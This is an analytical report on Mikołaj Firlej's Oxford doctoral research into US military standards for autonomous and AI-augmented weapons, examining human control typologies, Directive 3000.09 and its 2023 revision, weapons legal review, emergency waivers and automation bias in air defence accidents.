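# Mikołaj Firlej's Oxford doctoral thesis on military AI and autonomous weapons

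## What the thesis studies and what is known of it

Mikołaj Firlej, a Polish legal scholar and investor, wrote his doctoral thesis at Oxford's Faculty of Law on the standards emerging in the US military for autonomous weapons and for weapons augmented by artificial intelligence. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many academics hold that people should keep control over such weapons, a principle often called meaningful human control, but what it requires is disputed. Firlej studies how the US military turns the principle into working rules on what tests a weapon must pass, who has to approve it, and when an operator must be able to stop it.

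The definition of autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the directive as arguably the first official reference to human control of these weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The version reissued on 25 January 2023 keeps that wording, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The directive is an internal policy that does not bind the whole US government, and it does not cover cyberspace systems used for cyberspace operations.

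Autonomous weapons fall under international humanitarian law, which predates them and governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the weapon. One of its central duties is distinction, which allows forces to attack military objectives and active combatants but requires them to spare civilians, civilian objects and fighters who are out of action. As *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* explains, distinction also rules out indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Another duty, proportionality, forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Lawyers disagree about how far a machine could meet such duties, and under what supervision.

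States discuss these matters under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Autonomy has been on its agenda since 2014, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020) notes. According to Firlej (2023), in *Policy*, he has been the University of Oxford's delegate to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. His thesis, though, concerns the rules of a single military rather than the drafting of a treaty.

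### The record of the thesis

Two short biographies describe the thesis in nearly the same words but differ on which institution it studies. RUSI's *Mikolaj Firlej*, a profile at the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes the thesis as a study of the regulatory standards emerging in the US Department of Defense for AI-augmented and autonomous weapons. Firlej (2023), in *Bio* on his own website, names the US Air Force instead.

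Both descriptions can be true. The Air Force is part of the Department and bound by its directives, so a thesis could take the Air Force as its case and still draw conclusions about the whole Department. The difference affects how widely the findings apply, because each service has its own office for the legal review of new weapons, and what holds for Air Force lawyers may not hold for the Army's. The website is Firlej's own account, which counts in its favour, although profiles like RUSI's are often based on text that the person supplied. *Expeditions Announces Lead Up to 150 Million Euro Fund* (Biggs, 2025) gives a third description, of doctoral work on AI in autonomous weapons and how states will regulate them. That is probably a journalist's shorthand, and it is too little to show that the thesis compares several countries.

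The term "AI-augmented" makes the subject broader than the debate about "killer robots". It presumably covers weapons in which software assists a person without taking over the decision to fire, but neither biography defines it or explains "regulatory standards". In the 2020 article, a standard is a consensus guideline that a recognised body has approved and that is less binding than a legal rule, but the thesis may well use the word more loosely.

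AI Ecosystem's *Mikolaj Firlej*, a first-person note on a third-party website, is the only biography that gives a title for the thesis, "The Problematisation of Autonomous Weapon Systems". The exact title, the year of the award and the terms on which Oxford makes the text available remain unconfirmed. Firlej held the doctorate by 10 March 2023, the date on his own biography.

The title is plausible because the same unusual noun appears in the title of a book chapter that Firlej wrote on the US military. "Problematisation", a term associated with the French philosopher Michel Foucault, refers to how something comes to be seen as a problem that authorities have to manage. In their 2020 article, Firlej and Taeihagh write that a study of working rules may "problematize the content of a policy", citing a volume of Foucault's interviews. If the thesis takes a similar approach, it would mainly examine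 how US officials came to treat human control as something that needs rules, and what they took "human control" to mean. Whether the weapons are lawful would be secondary. This is only an inference from a title and a footnote.

Firlej has lectured at the University of Surrey's Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence. He is also co-founder and general partner of Expeditions Fund, a Warsaw venture capital firm that invests in dual-use companies, whose products serve both civilian and military customers. The firm has a financial interest in the subject. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026), one of its backers, announced that the firm's second fund closed at €197 million in July 2026 and is investing in autonomous systems in particular. Expeditions was founded in 2021, a year after the article, though Firlej says he began investing in technology in 2016.

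### Publications on the same question

None of the biographies summarises the thesis's argument. The nearest guide to it is what Firlej published on the same question, and Firlej (2023), in *Research*, lists three such works.

The article with Araz Taeihagh, a public policy scholar at the National University of Singapore, appeared in the journal *Regulation & Governance* in 2020. Its full text is freely available, and it is the only one of the three whose method and sources a reader can easily check. An essay from the same year, "Human Control or Human Judgment over Autonomous Weapons? Where lies the difference?", is in a collection from the Mikołaj Sienicki Institute. Its title refers to a real difficulty in the American position, since the directive uses the term "judgment" rather than "control", the term used in most of the international debate.

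The third work is the chapter *The problematisation of human control over lethal autonomous weapons*, in the volume *Regulating artificial intelligence in industry* (2021). Firlej lists it as a case study of the US Department of Defense, but Surrey's repository, which files it as Firlej (2022), has "US Department of State". Routledge, the publisher, has the same wording in its contents list, which suggests that the variant began with the book and that Surrey copied it. "State" is most likely a slip, since Firlej names the Department of Defense, which wrote the directive and runs the weapons programmes. The volume came out on 24 December 2021, late enough for some catalogues to date it 2022. Surrey's record has keywords instead of an abstract, and they evidently describe the whole book, since they include seaports, healthcare and facial images.

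This report therefore relies mostly on the article, which is an imperfect substitute for the thesis. Firlej wrote the article with Taeihagh, and about half of it concerns driverless cars. Its military evidence consists of rules for the Army and for the whole Department, with none specific to the Air Force, so it cannot settle which of the two descriptions of the thesis is better. The thesis may also differ from what Firlej and Taeihagh claimed in 2020.

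### How the article goes about it

Firlej and Taeihagh begin the article by arguing that too few writers on law and technology study how administrators work out the details of a general policy. These writers mostly ask whether an invention complies with general legal principles, or why people follow rules.

They also want to avoid arguments over the word "autonomy". Real machines do not fit neatly into a common scheme in the literature, which calls machines automatic if they respond mechanically to their surroundings, automated if they follow more complex rules, and autonomous if they learn in some way. One way to classify machines is by how much they depend on people when they observe, orient, decide and act, the four steps of a decision cycle known as the OODA loop. But this can differ between steps and between functions of the same weapon.

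The article lists at least four such functions, which are trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and in some cases navigates by itself, but it does not choose its target. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun with motion detectors, finds targets by itself, but its triggering, navigation and mobility are not autonomous. On this description, neither both selects and engages a target, so neither would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, though each is autonomous in some respect. Such cases help explain the article's dissatisfaction with the term. The article considers where the human role in the system is changing and whether regulators should act at the level of design or operation. In response, it distinguishes direct control, by an operator who can run or override the system, from indirect control, which people exercise beforehand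 through design, testing and legal review.

#### Operationalisation and implementation

The method's central term is operationalisation, the process by which officials turn a general policy into specific rules and procedures. According to the article, policies are vague for two reasons. Policymakers want them to survive changes in politics and markets, and they delegate some matters to specialised branches of the administration because those matters are too technical for them to decide.

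Implementation comes after operationalisation. It is the delivery of the policy in practice, so anyone who studies it has to look at what people do as well as at the formal rules. For example, a manual that lists the tests a weapon must pass before it reaches the troops would operationalise the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment. An engineer who runs those tests, or cuts them short, is implementing it. The article examines how officials interpret the policy's terms and what they emphasise. It does not cover outcomes, such as whether the weapon then makes fewer mistakes in combat.

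Because of this choice, Firlej and Taeihagh work from the top down, starting with the stated policy and moving to the detailed rules. Political scientists have often criticised this approach, arguing that it credits leaders with clearer aims and more control over what happens below them than they really have. Some prefer to start with lower-level officials, whom they see as the real makers of policy, and others combine the two approaches. Firlej and Taeihagh reply that the criticism applies to studies of implementation, which theirs is not.

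The reply is only partly convincing. It answers the complaint about command, because the article makes no claim about whether anybody obeys. It answers the complaint about clear aims less well. The directive never says which levels of judgment are "appropriate", so whoever writes the detailed rules may in effect be deciding the policy, and a top-down reading will tend to present that decision as mere specification. The article concedes that the main difficulty is saying where the policy ends and its specification begins. For example, it treats the directive as the policy, but treats the same document's enclosures, the annexes with procedures and responsibilities, as part of the rules that give the policy content.

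#### The documents

For the policy itself the article uses the directive, together with national security and defence strategies, the Pentagon's periodic defence reviews and its roadmaps for unmanned systems. For the detailed rules it turns to five kinds of material:

- the enclosures to the directive;
- an Army publication on targeting;
- the manual of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which the Department identifies the capabilities its forces need and how those capabilities must perform;
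- selected reports of the Defense Science Board;
- the rules for weapons review, the legal check of whether forces can lawfully use a new weapon, which takes place before fielding.

These sources do not all have the same authority. The Defense Science Board is an advisory body, so its reports are good evidence of what experts close to the Department worried about, but much weaker evidence of what the Department requires.

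The study covers 2012 to 2018, from the adoption of the directive to a new National Defense Strategy and a federal guidance document on driverless vehicles, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*. A few of the background strategies are slightly older. The study includes transport for contrast: the Department of Defense wants more automation but still writes a human role into its policy, while the Department of Transportation no longer assumes that a vehicle has a human driver. The two should be compared with some caution, because most of the specific civilian rules come from individual state legislatures rather than a military hierarchy.

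#### What such a study can show

A study of this kind can show how the US administration understands human control in its public documents, including which safeguards it names, which it makes compulsory, and which words it leaves open to interpretation. This is useful because debates about autonomous weapons often stay at the level of general principles, while an official text that requires a particular test or review gives people something specific to check and criticise.

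The typology cannot show what soldiers do. An operator with the authority to stop an attack may have too little time to do so, or may have learned to trust the machine and let it run. The paper acknowledges that empirical work on how people respond to the rules would add to the typology.

The article is also limited by secrecy, because it relies on public documents alone and some military rules are classified. These include rules of engagement, which set out when, how and to what degree forces may use force. Firlej and Taeihagh acknowledge that such rules may contain more detail about the specific tasks of human operators. So where the article reports that no guidance exists, for instance on how an operator should override a weapon, it is safest to conclude only that no public guidance existed by 2018. Public sources don't show whether a classified order filled the gap. The article also examines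 the 2012 version of the directive, so its findings about the text each need checking against the 2023 version.

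## Human control, human judgment and control by design

Firlej and Taeihagh object to regulating "autonomy" because the word describes a whole weapon, even though only some of its functions may depend on people. A single rule would suit neither the precision-guided munition nor the Samsung sentry gun well, because they go wrong at different points. Somebody may have picked the wrong target for the munition, while somebody may fire the gun at whatever set off its motion detector.

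The article cites several scales of autonomy, one with ten levels, but they do not remove the difficulty. A machine's place on such a scale depends on how often it needs an operator, how well it copes with uncertain surroundings, and how far it can handle the decisions its mission requires, and it may do well on one of these and badly on another.

The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a working paper for the CCW, gives a partial answer. It says the Department of Defense's definition depends on whether people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. This excludes navigation and mobility from the definition and makes the term usable.

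The resulting category is still very wide. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that it includes Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against incoming projectiles, and the Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars. Arguably it also includes landmines. The definition therefore identifies weapons that need examination but does not establish how much supervision each needs. Like Firlej and Taeihagh, Amoroso and Tamburrini would rather specify what people have to do than argue over what autonomy is.

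### Control and judgment

The directive requires human "judgment", which the US government distinguishes from "control". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction* (2018), another CCW working paper, explains the distinction most fully. Its main example is an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves the strikes it recommends by reflex, and so exercises little, if any, judgment.

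The paper also argues that taking control away from people can serve their intentions better. An Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The system does what its user wants, but it is a poor example of human judgment because the pilot exercises none at that moment. It is also an easy case, because practically every pilot wants to avoid crashing. It is much harder to program a system to do what a commander would want when a truck of uncertain ownership enters the target area.

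Human Rights Watch (2018), which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, regards "control", "intervention" and "judgment" as different words for the same concept. It notes that states add qualifiers such as "meaningful" to make clear that the control must not be illusory. On that reading, the reflexive operator doesn't have meaningful human control, and so is not an argument against it.

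Amoroso and Tamburrini give the idea more content. They argue that a person must fill three roles:

- a "fail-safe actor", who keeps a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage;
- an "accountability attractor", whom a court could hold criminally responsible for an unlawful attack;
- a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that decisions over people's lives come from a human being.

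A person who approves strikes by reflex is not an effective safeguard and hardly makes the moral decision, though a court might still hold someone responsible.

Although they use different terms, both sides reject a single level of human involvement for all weapons. The United States maintains that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that less involvement is sometimes better, as when the Phalanx gun system destroys incoming missiles faster than a human gunner could. Amoroso and Tamburrini, however, want a strict default under which a person chooses each target, either unaided or from a list that a program suggests. States would have to agree on any exception allowing weaker supervision. The US government would let its own officials choose the level of supervision, and its paper describes the directive as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed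 to make targeting "decisions".

According to Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, the CCW's expert group has since adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combines the two vocabularies but does not settle the question of the default.

### Direct and indirect control

US officials avoid the word "control", which may suggest a tool that depends on constant human input. Firlej and Taeihagh know this but use the word anyway, and they treat judgment exercised through design as a second kind of control. Their typology has five categories and covers both weapons and driverless cars.

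| Type of control | Who acts | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: in the loop | Person | Person |
| Direct: on the loop | System | Person |
| Direct: remote | System or person | Person |
| Indirect: design by default | System | System or person |
| Indirect: "ethical code" | System | System |

The article defines "in the loop" in two ways. In its discussion of weapons, the phrase covers machines that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. In its final typology, it means constant physical control, like that of a driver at the wheel. A weapon that picks a target and waits for human approval, like the one the reflexive operator uses, fits the first definition but hardly fits the second. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem by listing approval of a machine's choice as a separate level, below choosing the target oneself.

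A person on the loop lets the system act and can override it as a last resort. Firlej and Taeihagh call the military version a "finger on the button" and find it in a clause of the directive. The clause requires a weapon to end an engagement or request further human input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time its commander and operator intended. This is weaker evidence for a human override than they suggest, because a weapon that aborted automatically when a timer ran out would also comply.

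Remote control is direct control from a distance, and the operator may be either in or on the loop. The article's civilian example is California, whose 2018 rules let cars drive without a person inside if the manufacturer connected them to remote operators through a two-way communication link. An operator could watch several cars and take over when necessary. Firlej and Taeihagh compare this with the US approach to weapons because both combine a reliable design with a person as the last resort. The comparison is limited because a car that loses its link can usually stop at the roadside, while a missile in flight has no equally safe way to wait for instructions.

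Under design by default, people test the system and check its legal compliance beforehand, and either the system or a person may step in if something fails. An "ethical code" goes further, because nobody intervenes. People decide in advance which moral principles a car should follow when a crash is unavoidable, and the car applies them. Firlej and Taeihagh consider this a particularly human form of control because it requires a deliberate moral choice. However, they found no such guidelines for car developers in the rules they studied, and their table for weapons has no entry for an ethical code. The nearest military equivalent is probably the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, for weapons programmed to be more cautious about opening fire than soldiers are.

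### Weapons A and B

Firlej and Taeihagh test the boundary between direct and indirect control with two imaginary weapons. In both cases, a person frames the task at the start and the weapon decides on the specific target. Nobody can override Weapon A after that. Weapon B has an operator who can veto the attack, but only within a very short time. They ask whether a human controls Weapon B and give no definite answer. They argue that the operator needs to know on what legal, ethical and technical grounds to use the veto. Knowing this becomes harder still if the enemy has an autonomous weapon that nobody will call off.

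An example with invented numbers shows how little the veto may help. Suppose the operator of Weapon B has five seconds to stop an attack but needs eight seconds to understand the display and one more to press the button. To stop the attack in time, the operator must press the button before knowing whether the target is the right one. Now suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed attacks are mistaken. If the operator never uses the veto, all 10 go ahead, as they would with Weapon A. If the operator vetoes half the attacks at random, then on average 5 mistaken attacks and 45 sound ones go ahead, so the share of mistakes is still one in ten.

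Weapon B's one advantage is that its short veto lets the operator respond to a change that affects all targets. The United States gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after a commander has authorised an attack. An operator who hears of it over the radio can stop every attack without reading the display. But a short veto is nearly useless for telling a good target from a bad one.

### Automation bias and air defence

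Real air defence crews work with similar margins. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, reports that many short-range systems in automatic mode take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Operators of the US Patriot in the same mode have a few seconds to veto an engagement. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 over Iraq, killing three crew members. These were 2 of the system's 11 engagements in that campaign.

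More time would not be enough if operators accept the machine's decisions even when they are wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Firlej and Taeihagh cite this bias as a reason to doubt that an experienced operator will notice errors, and add that people may lose skills they hand over to machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini state that the bias gets worse when a person's only role, like that of Weapon B's operator, is to override decisions the machine has already made.

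The Tornado case fits this pattern. The Patriot misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, the aircraft did not respond to an electronic identification query, and the crew fired. Between the two wars with Iraq, the US Army had become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced its crews' training and experience. The officer who decided to fire was 22 and had just finished training.

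Other disasters show that neither speed nor excessive trust explains every such failure. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew had about four minutes, and they believed the aircraft was descending when their system showed it climbing. Some analysts therefore class the case as under-trust, the opposite of automation bias. Bode and Watts attribute it mainly to the complexity of the work that people and machines had to do together. In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. They had about ten seconds to interpret their radar data, but they were probably operating the system manually.

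Bode and Watts chose these cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often supervision fails, but they do show that a person with formal authority over a weapon may be unable to exercise that authority well. For control to be meaningful, Bode and Watts argue, operators must understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choices. The United States draws a milder lesson from the Patriot accidents, that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent such mistakes. Bode and Watts agree that training is necessary, but doubt that it can make up for a job in which people mostly watch and then have seconds to act. The typology records who may intervene, but not whether they have the time and knowledge to do so.

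### Whether design is a form of control

Firlej and Taeihagh define indirect control as the level of trust one can have in a system's performance. That trust comes from reliable and predictable behaviour, and it does not require knowing how the machine works inside. This definition is open to a more basic doubt, because trust is different from control. An airline passenger, for example, may have very good reason to trust the aircraft but no say in where it goes.

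*Operationalising human control*, an article on the military website Grounded Curiosity, takes the strict view that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during an attack. On this view, autonomous weapons may have to operate at human speed. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise include "control by design" in their proposed treaty only alongside training and control in use. Control by design is meant to give operators information they can understand, so that they can supervise properly.

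Wood gives the best reply, arguing that a person can control a machine by setting its limits in advance. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, although the device makes every adjustment. Wood applies this to an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its user can keep it away from farmland, or release it only at night when farmers are indoors. The user can also specify what a target must look and sound like, and set the weapon to deactivate after an hour. These limits determine what the weapon will hit, even though nobody can recall it.

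On this view, Weapon A, released into a small and well-understood area, may be under better control than Weapon B. Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out a decision its user has really made, and "will-offloading" if the user defers to the machine's judgment. Software that recommends targets can be will-offloading even if a human approves every strike.

The reply is persuasive for limits that the user sets, but not for everything that Firlej and Taeihagh count as indirect control. A commander who chooses the place, the time and the type of target changes what the weapon does, while a successful test only gives the commander reason to expect that those limits will hold. Firlej and Taeihagh's general list of requirements also includes a data recorder, which helps investigators after an accident but does not control the weapon during it. They would do better to count the limits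 as control and the tests as reasons to trust those limits.

Even good limits can become outdated after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that an enemy may move a radar next to a school while a Harpy is already circling. They accept advance limits as sufficient only if the area and time are so narrow that a person still recognisably chooses the target. A salvo fired at a particular line of tanks meets this test, but Britain's Brimstone missile does not when it searches a designated "kill box" for targets. The Royal Air Force had Brimstone modified so that people could select its targets by laser, because the original version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. That change met the requirements of one campaign and does not show that the autonomous mode is unlawful everywhere.

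Wood concedes that precautions must increase with the time and distance between release and impact. Wood also assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field. The remaining dispute is over how much can change after release before the earlier decision no longer counts as control.

Another difficulty is deciding whose control a system's design represents. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, treats designers and regulators as "distal" controllers, who influence a system from further away than its driver or operator. This supports Firlej and Taeihagh's decision to count design as control, although Calvert's framework is conceptual and draws heavily on work about automated driving. The framework builds on two conditions from earlier philosophical work. "Tracking" requires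 the system to respond to human reasons, and "tracing" requires at least one person who can exert control and bears moral responsibility for what the system does. Wood rejects a strict tracking condition because a thermostat does not respond to moral reasons and the law does not require weapons to respond to them.

The tracing condition is harder to dismiss. An engineer who sets the threshold for recognising a tank affects every later mission without knowing the circumstances of any. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that after an unlawful attack, engineers, programmers and legal reviewers could each claim that they had only a limited part in it. The commander who set the limits for that mission is most likely to meet the condition, but only if the commander understood the weapon well enough to foresee what it would do.

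## Whether US military rules secure human control

Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 gives little confidence that people will keep an appropriate level of control, because officials can set most of its safeguards aside in an emergency. Their argument has five steps:

1. The directive requires designs that allow appropriate human judgment. It also requires a way to end or pause an engagement that does not go as intended.
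2. The directive leaves open what level of judgment is appropriate and when an operator should override the weapon.
3. Tests cannot cover everything that learning software might do.
4. In cases of "urgent military operational need", which the directive does not define, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive everything except legal review.
5. Weapons review is therefore the only safeguard at the design stage that always binds.

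The directive is as vague as they argue, and tests of learning software have these limits. But the waiver covers less than they suppose, so the last step of their argument does not follow.

### Judgment and override in the 2012 directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), so its drafters had no model to copy. The policy partly explains what judgment requires. Operators must have controls they can readily understand once trained, feedback on the system's state, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have had suitable training.

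These are conditions for judging well, but they do not specify how much judgment is required. The directive sets no minimum time for considering a target, no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise, and no list of facts an operator must know before letting an attack go ahead.

Firlej and Taeihagh are also right that the directive gives operators no guidance on when to step in. But they go too far in treating a human override as a requirement for every autonomous weapon outside an emergency. The directive has a separate category of "human-supervised" weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. It requires such supervision only for certain defensive weapons, such as those that protect a base against incoming missiles, which can then skip an extra round of approval by senior officials. Those officials may also approve a weapon that nobody can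 stop after launch, provided it meets the directive's other conditions.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office later rewrote the directive, reads it the same way. His *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) gives the example of an air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision in an area without communications, so nobody can overrule it in flight. He locates the human judgment in the commander's decision to authorise force and the operator's decision to launch.

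Even officers have misunderstood the policy. In 2021 a colonel working on defences against drones said that it required a person within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. He was "simply wrong", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The directive keeps a person responsible for the attack, which is a much weaker guarantee than requiring a person to authorise it.

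### Testing software that learns

If nobody can recall a weapon, its users depend heavily on testing. Firlej and Taeihagh write that the organisation sponsoring a weapon ordinarily first lists what the weapon must be able to do, then weighs the risks against the operational benefits. Testing has been manageable partly because people watch most systems continuously and can correct them when they go wrong.

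Software that learns from experience is harder to test, because it may respond differently tomorrow to a situation it handled correctly today. The Defense Science Board judged in 2016 that conventional testing was inadequate for such software. The Department's 2013 roadmap had described its test ranges as adequate for systems with very limited autonomy, which implies that more autonomous systems would need something better.

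Suppose a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials. A weapon that errs on average once in every 100 attacks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. The trials are therefore good evidence against an error rate much above 1 per cent, but they cannot show that the rate is zero. Their value also depends on how closely they resemble the battlefield. If the software learns something new afterwards, the trials will have tested only an earlier version of the weapon.

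Part of this difficulty affects all complex software, which people still find worth testing. Engineers can train a model and then freeze it, so testers examine the same program the troops will use. The serious problem is software that keeps changing in the field.

Under the 2012 directive, any change to a system after its initial operational tests requires new verification, including a regression test to check that the update has not broken something that used to work. Firlej and Taeihagh do not discuss this rule. Read literally, it would require a weapon that relearned after every mission to be retested each time. The lack of a standard for continuous testing, which the article criticises, may therefore hinder the use of such weapons as well as leave them poorly supervised.

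### What weapons review checks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether new weapons are legal. The United States has not joined, but it has had its own review system since 1974.

Firlej and Taeihagh write that the United States regards the duty as customary international law, which can bind states that have not signed the treaty. But their footnote supports only the existence of the 1974 system, and a practice becomes customary law only if states also believe that the law requires it. This matters little for a weapons developer, because the Department's own rules require the review.

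Reviewers ask three questions:

- Does a specific treaty or customary rule prohibit the weapon?
- Does the weapon by its nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering in its regular or intended use?
- Is the weapon by its nature indiscriminate in its normal or intended use?

They may then approve the weapon, attach conditions, or ask for corrections and a second review. Conditions can become part of training and the rules of engagement.

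The questions cover the weapon and its normal use, but the lawfulness of an attack also depends on what surrounds the target. An anti-ship missile that reliably recognises warships would pass if no treaty banned it, its warhead caused no unusual suffering, and it hit the right targets on the open sea. If a commander then fired it at a patrol boat moored beside a crowded ferry, the missile could select the right target and still kill far more civilians than destroying the boat could justify.

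Firlej and Taeihagh think autonomous weapons are particularly unlikely to be able to make such proportionality judgments with current technology. A careful reviewer could forbid the missile's use in harbours, but the restriction would work only if commanders obeyed it.

None of the three questions is about human control, so a weapon that nobody supervises can pass the legal review if its normal use is lawful. Reviewers also rely on test results, since they can hardly decide whether a weapon is indiscriminate without evidence of what it hits. If officials waived the tests but kept the legal review, the lawyers would have little evidence to base it on.

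### How far the waiver reaches

The waiver is in section 2 of the directive's third enclosure. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may request it from the Deputy Secretary. The waiver covers "the requirements outlined in section 1 of this enclosure", except legal review. Section 1 lists what the same three officials must confirm before a weapon enters formal development and again before fielding. For example, before development they must confirm that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that there are plans for testing.

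The underlying duties also appear in other parts of the Department of Defense's text. The opening policy section requires weapons to allow human judgment by design, undergo rigorous testing, and be able to end an engagement or seek further input. It also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to follow the law of war. The second enclosure describes the tests, and the fourth requires the military services to carry them out and train the operators.

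The waiver does not mention any of these provisions. On the plain text, a service with a waiver may skip the senior officials' approval but must still test the weapon and design it to allow human judgment. The law of war would bind US forces even without the directive.

Firlej and Taeihagh describe the waiver as lifting the requirements for testing and for the "finger on the button", as if the officials' checklist were the only source of those requirements. They could reply that a duty has little effect if nobody checks it. This reply has some merit, because "appropriate" judgment is so vague that a service eager to field a weapon could easily convince itself that it had complied, and the senior officials are best placed to object.

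An emergency waiver leaves the rules in force but removes much of the supervision that would make a service follow them. The one remaining check from outside the services would be the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official who must evaluate whether the weapons under that office's oversight have been tested sufficiently. But a later Deputy Secretary can rewrite the directive.

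The public record does not show whether officials have ever used the waiver. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or officials had waived it. Human Rights Watch reports that an official declined to discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023.

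### The 2023 revision

The core of the directive did not change in 2023, as Garamone reported for the Department of Defense in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). But the Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) changed several clauses that the article's argument depends on.

| Clause | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | "Human operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon | "Operator", defined as a person |
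| Senior review | The same three officials before development and before fielding | Three officials at each stage, with a different under secretary for research and for acquisition |
| Later versions of an approved weapon | No separate rule on senior review | New review if algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Testing | New tests after any change | Adds tests of AI and monitoring after fielding, with more discretion over retesting |
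| Waiver | Three officials may ask, and legal review is excepted | Any one of four officials may ask, and the clause has no exception for legal review |

The missing word "human" makes no practical difference, because an operator is still a person by definition. The new version no longer requires senior review for supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, whereas the old exemption covered only crewed vehicles and bases. But it adds conditions for weapons that still go to review. They must stay within the geographic area the commander intended, and their design and planned use must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

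The revision's testing rules come closer to dealing with software that changes. Testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms rapidly, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. The directive also requires an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no figures. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, which describes what tests can provide more accurately than the old promise to "ensure" it. Officials still have to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

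The new waiver in the 2023 text makes it even harder to argue that only weapons review binds. It covers the whole section on senior review, including the legal review listed there. If a waiver removed a duty wherever it appeared in the directive, even weapons review might not survive. A separate paragraph, outside the waiver, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. But if that requirement survives because it is outside the waiver, so do the other duties outside it, including testing and design for human judgment.

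#### Criticism and defence of the revision

Human Rights Watch finds the revision inadequate for broader reasons. The directive still does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It permits weapons that target people, subject to a review that officials can waive, and it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The organisation also objects that the revision changed "shall" to "will", which a Pentagon official attributed to the Department's style guide, and removed several references to "control". The official said that word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

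Human Rights Watch's objection to the new definition of an "unintended engagement" is weaker. The old definition covered force that damaged people or objects operators did not intend to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the directive now ignores harm to civilians from an attack on the right target. But it leaves out the end of the definition, which in both versions covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

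Horowitz defends the directive as a way to enable autonomous weapons while making sure they work and are lawful. It prohibits no type of weapon, and the senior review is a checklist of requirements that all weapons must meet anyway. The extra review should also give soldiers more confidence in unfamiliar weapons. Horowitz rejects "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons have.

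This account supports the narrow reading of the waiver, since waiving the review would leave the rules it checks in force. It also supports much of the critics' case, because if the review adds no new requirement, the rules require no more human judgment for a weapon that chooses its own targets than for a conventional missile. Yet the operator of a conventional guided missile has usually selected the target or group of targets, while the user of an autonomous weapon may know only what kind of thing it will attack. Horowitz accepts that this difference matters in practice, and expects an autonomous tank to need much more oversight than a missile used against aircraft or ships.

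### The rules in late 2026

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. Horowitz described it as governing policy in May 2025, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treated its review process as current in the summer of 2026. Tan was still arguing for an update that July in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). No replacement was known by early December, although the Department was changing quickly in other ways.

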